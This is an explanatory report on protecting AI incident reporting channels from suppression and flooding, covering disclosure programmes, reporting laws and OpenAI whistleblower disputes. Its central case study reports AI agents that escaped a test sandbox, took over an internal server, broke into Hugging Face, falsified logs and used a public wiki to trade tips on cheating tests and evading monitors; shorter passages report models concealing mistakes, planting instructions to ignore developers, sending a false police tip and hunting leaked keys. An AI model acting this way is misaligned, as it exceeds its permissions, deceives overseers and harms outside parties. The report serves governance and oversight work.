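# Protecting AI incident reporting channels from suppression and flooding

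## How AI reporting channels work and where they can fail

An AI reporting channel is any way for a person or organisation to report a failure, flaw or wrongdoing involving an AI system to someone who can act on it. It may be a web form, an email address, a government hotline or a meeting with a regulator. Developers test their models before release, but tests cannot anticipate everything that happens in public use, so developers and governments learn of many failures from reports. Automated monitoring has not removed the need for people to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

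Suppression and flooding can both prevent important reports from being acted on. Suppression means stopping, delaying, altering or deterring reports so that they do not lead to action. Flooding means sending more reports than the receiver can assess, whether deliberately or not and whether the reports are true or false. The two problems need different remedies, and a measure against one can make the other worse.

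### Three kinds of channel

Incident reports cover incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a recent case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The company could report such an event to the system's developer, and anyone who heard of it could submit it to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The law requires reports of the gravest events. Under California's SB 53, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if, for instance, it loses control of the model and someone dies or is injured. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*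 (2024) that mandatory reports need to be supplemented by voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and by citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

A flaw disclosure is a report of a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a safety, security or other policy to be violated, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. Flaws include vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software that an attacker could exploit. Usually, an outside researcher sends the disclosure to the developer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes one case in which a research team led by Boucher warned several companies that characters invisible to a human reader could mislead their commercial language models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

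Whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger, usually from inside an organisation. They may go to a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislator or the press. In July 2024, for example, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's employment and severance agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to regulators. This channel is the easiest of the three to suppress before a report is written, because an employee may lose a job, while an outside researcher whom a company ignores loses some time.

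### Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling a product's maker about a vulnerability privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The *CERT Guide to CVD* is a handbook from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, when users install the fix. A reporter can write to the vendor or to a coordinator, a third party that relays reports and manages cases involving many vendors. The private period, called an embargo, gives the vendor time to repair the product before attackers can read about the weakness, and its end date gives the reporter some leverage over a vendor that would prefer to do nothing.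 This process is harder to apply to AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that one flaw can affect several companies' models at once, and the finder must then notify each company separately. Some model behaviours also have no direct fix, and a deadline puts much less pressure on the vendor when publication would expose a weakness that nobody can yet repair.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% ran a bug bounty, while about 16% invited reports without paying for them. Only 33 of the programmes published what they would pay for AI vulnerabilities. Of those, 20 paid the same as for ordinary software vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own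 security work, and they give researchers a reason to report a weakness rather than withhold it. But they also encourage people to submit speculative reports in the hope of being paid. The curl project, which maintains a widely used file-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell below 5%.

### One report, stage by stage

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain prompt makes a company's AI assistant show one customer's records to another. The researcher first needs somewhere to report it, but 36% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no public channel. Where channels exist, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about them, and only three of the 12 reporting systems they compared allowed anonymous reports. A report can also be rejected as out of scope. All nine policy mentions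 of improper data access put it in scope, so the leaked records would probably qualify. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, probably would not, since eight of 11 policy mentions exclude it. Fear of a lawsuit can also stop researchers from reporting. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% include a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, compared with 18% of the rest.

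Flooding at the submission stage is possible mostly because AI tools can produce a plausible report quickly, while checking one still takes a lot of work. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) call the result "AI-DDoS", after the denial-of-service attacks that knock a website offline by overwhelming it with traffic. They found that overwhelmed open-source projects often respond by restricting access, and some have stopped accepting outside vulnerability reports altogether. Flooding then has the same effect as suppression, because honest reporters can't submit their reports either.

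Next the company should acknowledge the report. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with four other agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, recommends replying within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also advises companies to keep these reports out of customer support inboxes, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. Silence is the easiest way to suppress a report because it requires no decision that anyone could challenge. In a flood, silence may also mean that nobody has opened the message, and the reporter cannot tell which has happened. A fixed rule lets the reporter act without knowing the reason. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* counts a vendor as non-responsive after repeated attempts at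 contact and at least two weeks of silence, provided that the agreed embargo date has passed. If the parties set no embargo date, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. The reporter may then publish or bring in a coordinator.

Triage is the first sorting of reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes it as the primary point of control in vulnerability reporting, so it is also where one person can do the most damage. A reviewer can wrongly dismiss a researcher's report by marking it a duplicate, out of scope or trivial. This may be an honest mistake, or the reviewer may be a compromised insider, meaning someone who uses authorised access to a channel against its purpose. Flooding also does the most harm at triage. Reviewers used to take a well-written report as a sign of careful work,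 but novices and attackers can now produce text in the expected form. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes bug bounty reports with fabricated evidence that look convincing at first but take maintainers hours to disprove.

A report that survives triage goes to someone who tries to reproduce the fault and find its cause. An investigation can fail for lack of records. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, and that anonymous reports can make follow-up questions difficult or impossible. A high volume of reports also slows investigations, because even a true report takes time to confirm. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated "reproducers", the code or steps that are supposed to trigger a bug again, compared with 5.14%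 of other reproducers.

The company must then fix the leak, restrict the assistant or accept the risk. If it refuses to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's obligation to the company over. Delay is harder for outsiders to judge, because a company that is stalling and one with a difficult repair both ask for more time. CERT/CC suggests considering how responsive the company has been so far. Junk reports should have been filtered out by this stage, but a flood of true reports will still get through, and the same few engineers have to handle them all.

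Publication, the last stage, lets users protect themselves and lets other developers look for the same flaw in their own systems. CISA warns against non-disclosure agreements that bind the researcher, long embargoes, and silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes, so that far fewer users install the repair. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes that a report can take days, weeks or months to enter an incident database, and that these databases draw heavily on news stories and so favour newsworthy events. A technical fault that killed nobody may never appear in them. Flooding at this stage affects organisations that run the software, because they must decide which of many published fixes to install first.

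### Deliberate and accidental floods, false and true reports

Someone who deliberately floods a channel wants it to fail, or wants to pass off one opinion as many. They may use a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent people. An accidental flood comes from many senders who each want something ordinary, such as a bounty, a line on a CV or a bug fixed. The AI-DDoS that Afroz and colleagues describe is accidental. Practitioners told them of contributors padding their public profiles for the job market, and the damage came from all these contributions together. Attackers could use the same tools to jam a channel on purpose, but the better-documented deliberate floods happened outside AI, on government comment forms and social platforms.

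How senders respond to a defence depends on their intent. If a project stops paying for reports, people who came for the money tend to leave, but an attacker, who has other motives, will study the new rules and write reports that get past them.

Whether the reports are true matters at least as much. Until recently, most complaints were about false reports, but Liu and colleagues found that AI reports are becoming more reliable. Reports with some AI involvement rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and among those that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share grew by 4.89 percentage points a quarter. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman has also described a shift from low-quality AI submissions to "real reports". Liu and colleagues studied public bug reports of every kind, so their findings are only indirect evidence about private security channels,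 but the trend is clear. A flood of valid reports is a sign of better detection, but it also creates more work for whoever has to do the repairs. Better filtering will not help much, because few of the reports can be discarded. Liu and colleagues also found that reports of bugs discovered by AI drew 0.93 fewer maintainer actions each than comparable reports. Maintainers may therefore be giving less attention to a group of reports that is becoming more reliable.

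Senders can do part of the checking before they submit a report. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs under rules that required reproducible evidence, verified claims and a human responsible for each report. Maintainers accepted 69.81% of them.

### A worked example of reading capacity

Suppose a team can read 20 reports a week and receives three, all genuine, so it reads them all. Then 97 junk reports start arriving each week as well, written well enough that nobody can tell them from the genuine ones without reading them. The team picks 20 of the 100 at random. On average, it reads 20 × 3/100 = 0.6 genuine reports a week, or three every five weeks.

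The team installs a filter that passes 90% of genuine reports and 10% of junk. Each week 2.7 genuine and 9.7 junk reports get through, and the team can read all 12.4, so the number of genuine reports it reads rises to 2.7. Then the junk increases tenfold, to 970 reports a week. The filter now passes 97 junk reports along with the 2.7 genuine ones. The team again has to pick 20 at random, so it reads about 0.54 genuine reports a week (2.7 × 20/99.7).

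| Junk reports a week | Filter | Reports awaiting a reader | Genuine reports read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | none | 100 | 0.6 |
| 97 | yes | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| 970 | yes | 99.7 | 0.54 |
| 970 | none | 973 | 0.06 |

With this filter, the team can keep up until junk reaches 173 reports a week, less than twice the starting volume. Above that, genuine reports start to go unread. The filter is still useful at 970 junk reports a week, where the team would do about nine times worse without it. But to get back to 2.7, the team would need a filter that passes under 1.8% of junk while losing no more genuine reports than before, and a sender with a text generator may need almost no extra effort or money to increase the volume another tenfold.

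The filter also discards some genuine reports, regardless of how many arrive. Here it loses 0.3 a week, about 16 a year, and extra reading time cannot recover them because they never reach a reader. A filter that learns what good reports usually look like could well reject unusual ones more often, such as a report of a new kind of flaw or a first report from someone who does not know the conventions.

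If all 100 reports were genuine, the team would read 20 with or without the filter. A rough ranking by severity would then do more good than any test of authenticity, because it would help the team choose which 20 to read.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim's framework, published in November 2025, helps identify which design features make a reporting channel prone to which failures. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and described the design of any such system along seven dimensions. The last column below is an inference from their case studies; they do not sort the dimensions this way.

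| Dimension | Options | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Suppression |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Both |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Flooding |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, situations (hazards exposed to the outside world), near misses, harm events | Flooding |
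| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Suppression |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Suppression |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Suppression |

Whether a reporting system aims at learning or accountability affects suppression, because people hold back reports that could bring them a fine. For the same reason, few systems manage to pursue both goals. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. A legal duty to report can overcome reluctance, but only if the law defines the duty tightly. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Anonymity lowers the fear of reprisal, though Wei and Heim found that it persists even in anonymous systems. What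 happens after a report also affects later reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

The number of reports a channel receives depends on the types of incident and the level of risk it covers. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can leave a system "inundated", and that product complaints can crowd out safety reports. The hardest choice is whether to include near misses. They are valuable because they reveal a danger before it hurts anyone, but one estimate from healthcare puts them at up to 300 times as common as harm events. If a regulator asks AI companies to report every near miss, the companies have one less excuse for not reporting, but the regulator may receive more reports than it can read.

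Wei and Heim treat the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard among voluntary reporting systems. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The US railway regulator copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models. The FAA also runs other voluntary programmes in partnership with labour unions, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

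## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of incident reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do so. California and the European Union already required the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, so the breach was an early test of those rules. California officials concluded that the state's law did not apply, and the public first heard about the breach from Hugging Face.

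### Who detected the breach and who disclosed it

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest timeline. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities, in an isolated sandbox without internet access. They got out through Artifactory, which OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages, and went looking for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

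Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and gave the first public notice of it on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found an OpenAI hostname during its own investigation. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until Hugging Face informed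 it several weeks later. OpenAI's dates indicate a delay of about a week, and in its account each company held part of the evidence.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took Artifactory offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

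According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Staff saw these events and dealt with them one at a time, and apparently nobody connected them and told anyone who could have stopped the tests. The company's account does not describe anyone hiding the events.

The date regulators learned of OpenAI's role is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in the week of the announcement that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

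### Incidents that outsiders found

In May, two months before the breach, OpenAI agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits and used the pages to trade tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned them up as spam.

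Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

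*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. This is better evidence that staff knew, but it doesn't explain why the company kept quiet. In The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI says it regarded the episode as misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) of a kind it had already described publicly. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which companies have an established procedure.

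By September 10, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and many lacked independent confirmation. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him.

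Outsiders could find these incidents because the agents wrote on public pages and, on DseWiki, about half of them used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. An agent that misbehaves on a private network leaves nothing for volunteers to find, so nobody outside the companies can say how many similar incidents have occurred.

### What the law required

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report |
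|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, sooner if people are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on severity | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | State government |

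SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists what the term covers:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

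An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Officials did not go through the definition in public, but their reasoning is easy to guess. The agents stole credentials and code, not OpenAI's model weights, and although OpenAI lost control of the agents, nobody was hurt.

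The deception clause comes closest to applying, since the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But the clause excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED and Mission Local both understand the law to exclude tests like OpenAI's. That reading is debatable, because ExploitGym measures hacking, not whether a model will deceive its developer. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

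California State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, had described it more broadly. A press release on his Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and did not mention that someone had to be hurt.

With a definition this narrow, an incident can stay hidden without anyone breaking a rule. The company compares the event with the list, finds no injury and files nothing. The state cannot question that judgement because it doesn't know the event happened. Reports that do arrive are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. Until the state publishes its first summary in 2027, outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet year had few incidents or only few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee,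 said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Anyone can report an incident through the state's online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face or a wiki moderator could have used it. But an outsider rarely knows enough about a developer's internal tests to show that an event fits the definition.

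The EU's duty is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the deadlines at five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all.

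OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, although a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. On September 7 a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the press had the story. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

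The California and EU deadlines both start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. The date OpenAI became aware of its escaping agents is debatable. It could be May 26, when one team saw some of them online, or July 20, when staff linked them to the Hugging Face breach. A company whose teams do not pass warnings up to management can argue for the later date, so poor internal reporting may give it more time to notify the regulator.

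The AI Office has since sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests to Anthropic concern a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

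### OpenAI's disclosure process

On September 16, OpenAI published six more incidents and a process for disclosing such cases in future. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe models that concealed mistakes, searched GitHub for leaked access keys and uploaded files to public websites. One unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore messages from developers into the summaries of its work that it kept for later use. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The oldest incident dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it.

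Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure should appear within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation should appear within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. These will generally be complex and involve third parties.

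OpenAI says the process favours transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

Several people can still stop or delay a report. The reviewers can decide that a case does not qualify, or put it on the slowest track. Security and legal staff can ask for a delay. If an employee appeals, senior leadership decides. All of these people work for OpenAI, and the process, as Fried and Sabin describe it, does not send disputed cases to anyone outside the company. An appeal to leadership helps when a middle manager is blocking a report, but it would not have helped much with the wiki incident if, as Reuters' sources say, executives kept it quiet.

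OpenAI says that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay publication. Some delay is reasonable. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and publishing full details before JFrog, the tool's developer, could fix it would have helped attackers. This justifies withholding technical details, but it doesn't justify hiding that an incident took place. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. Making that notice compulsory would solve the problem.

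The slowest track covers incidents that affect outsiders, who most urgently need to know. OpenAI has shown that it can move faster. It announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering the link, long before it had finished investigating. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could not have kept its role quiet for long.

### The federal response

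In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to alert the government. It also reports that a day later, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

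The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if it affects no one outside the company. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this definition, and the wiki incident probably does too. So does the takeover of Artifactory that responders found on July 5, before the agents had reached Hugging Face. The agencies also define control near misses and offer channels for reporting them. They ask developers to keep logs that agents cannot alter, find the root cause of an incident and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

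These practices fill many of the gaps in SB 53, but companies are free to ignore them. A duty to disclose immediately also does not speed up detection. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. With immediate disclosure, the police would have heard some days sooner, but the incident would still have gone undetected for two months.

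### Would GovAI's recommendations have helped?

The case supports some of GovAI's seven recommendations for reporting laws more strongly than others. The most relevant is that laws should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers may test their most capable models with some safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did here, so a law that exempts evaluations leaves out some of the riskiest work.

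GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, with someone checking that they do, and to share the lessons across the industry. Events in early July support this. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, and the agents found another way out within about a day. A regulator could hardly have inspected the repairs in that time, but a rule keeping such tests off until the developer understands the root cause would have applied.

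The case for independent investigations is also strong. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but set the terms of their work. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them.

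Better ways to tell whose agent did something would have helped Hugging Face, which could not identify the attacker's model from its own investigation. They would also help the volunteers, who could not link most of the affected sites to any company. But the agents on the wiki discussed using Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, so a label that an agent can remove is not enough. Developers would need to record outgoing traffic themselves, which overlaps with GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve. Investigators need records that the agents cannot change, especially since these agents falsified some of theirs.

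There is weaker evidence for GovAI's remaining proposal, a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors can learn from a frank report what a company knew and when, which is a good reason for its lawyers to prefer silence. If lawyers did resist a wider investigation at OpenAI, such protection might have removed one of their objections. But OpenAI denies that lawyers resisted, and says it kept quiet about the wiki because of how it had classified the incident. Overly generous protection could also shield a company that had ignored repeated warnings.

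### Near misses and the risk of overload

GovAI's proposal to make near misses reportable would have covered the warning signs at OpenAI, but the deadline would have determined whether reports were due before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The table below shows when a report on each sign would have been due under California's 15-day deadline, the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and the 72-hour deadline that New York will apply from 2027.

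| What OpenAI saw | Date | Due in 15 days | Due in 5 days | Due in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access | May 26 | June 10 | May 31 | May 29 |
| Alert traced to ExploitGym | June 27 | July 12 | July 2 | June 30 |
| Agents in control of Artifactory | July 5 | July 20 | July 10 | July 8 |

Under California's 15-day deadline, only a report on the events of May would have arrived before the break-in, and only if staff had recognised the importance of those events at the time. The takeover of Artifactory was much harder to overlook, but a report on it could legally have arrived a week after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. Even the five-day deadline would have left the regulator only one day to read the report and act on it.

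More reports would also take regulators more time to read. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare ratio of up to 300 near misses for each harm event. At that ratio, a regulator that receives ten reports of harm a year would also receive up to 3,000 reports of near misses. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it depends heavily on what counts as one event. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board at OpenAI and about 700 joined the attack. A good rule would require a single report on the whole episode rather than the hundreds that a badly written rule could produce.

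Duplicate reports are already a problem in public databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries. The monitor created three entries about the wiki within three days. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the incident began in May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the Hugging Face breach. Counting entries would give three incidents instead of two, with the wrong dates for one of them. Reports from the developer should be more accurate because it has the logs, and only a few companies would have to file such reports.

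A regulator could limit the load by asking for prompt reports only when an agent gets past a control meant to contain it, such as a block on internet access. All three events in the table would probably qualify. Less serious near misses could go into a periodic summary. California already has a schedule for this, because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

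## OpenAI employees who raised safety concerns, 2024 to 2026

When a developer doesn't disclose an incident, its employees may be the only people who know about it, and they are also the reporters the developer has the most power over. At OpenAI, the dispute over that power began in 2024 with the contracts that departing staff had to sign. By October 2026, it was about three safety researchers the company had fired, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

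### Exit agreements and vested equity

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had already earned nearly $2 million in company equity. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and he refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the company backed down after the press covered the story.

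A confidentiality agreement covers a company's secrets, but a non-disparagement promise also rules out criticism based entirely on public information. Employees who signed got nothing new in return. They kept what they had already earned, which those who refused could lose. Outsiders then could not tell whether former staff who stayed silent had no concerns or had signed away the right to voice them.

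CapEdge reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2024 the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. The equity provisions were a key issue in a letter that two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, sent to Altman that month.

This was probably the easiest pressure on OpenAI's staff to remove. The terms were in writing and applied to many people, which made them much easier to examine than a decision to fire one person. That also meant one employee could expose them and the company could withdraw them for everyone.

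### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, 11 people who worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind signed a public letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its signatories said that the sweeping secrecy terms in their contracts kept them from speaking up about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not illegal.

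Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the most contentious demand in the insiders' letter, that companies should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". In the full letter, which VentureBeat printed, the signatories also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that, where such a process existed, employees should try it first and should not release confidential information unnecessarily, so their demand was much narrower than a general right to leak.

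Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group called the company reckless without giving many details. The criticism is fair, but the signatories were complaining about agreements that stopped them from giving details. Readers could not tell whether the signatories were withholding serious facts because of the agreements or had only a general unease. An independent recipient could have heard the details in private and judged how serious they were.

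The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employment and severance agreements took a dispute about AI safety to a financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sayidali and colleagues explain that no federal law specifically protected AI employees, but that Congress and the SEC had made rules after the 2008 financial crisis against the tactics companies used to buy silence.

In August a US senator asked Altman for records of any changes to the agreements, any SEC investigations, and employees' requests to disclose information, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Those requests matter because an employee who must ask permission before speaking to a regulator alerts the company that a report is coming.

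In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it banned retaliation against whistleblowers and gave them a reporting channel, as it required its suppliers to do. OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns. Such a policy can forbid managers from firing someone for speaking up, but it helps little when the company gives a different reason for the dismissal, as OpenAI did in both of the disputes that followed.

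### The January 2026 dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the story on February 10, and the campaign group Demand Progress summarised it the next day in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026).

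OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. The company said that the firing had nothing to do with them and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, say that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

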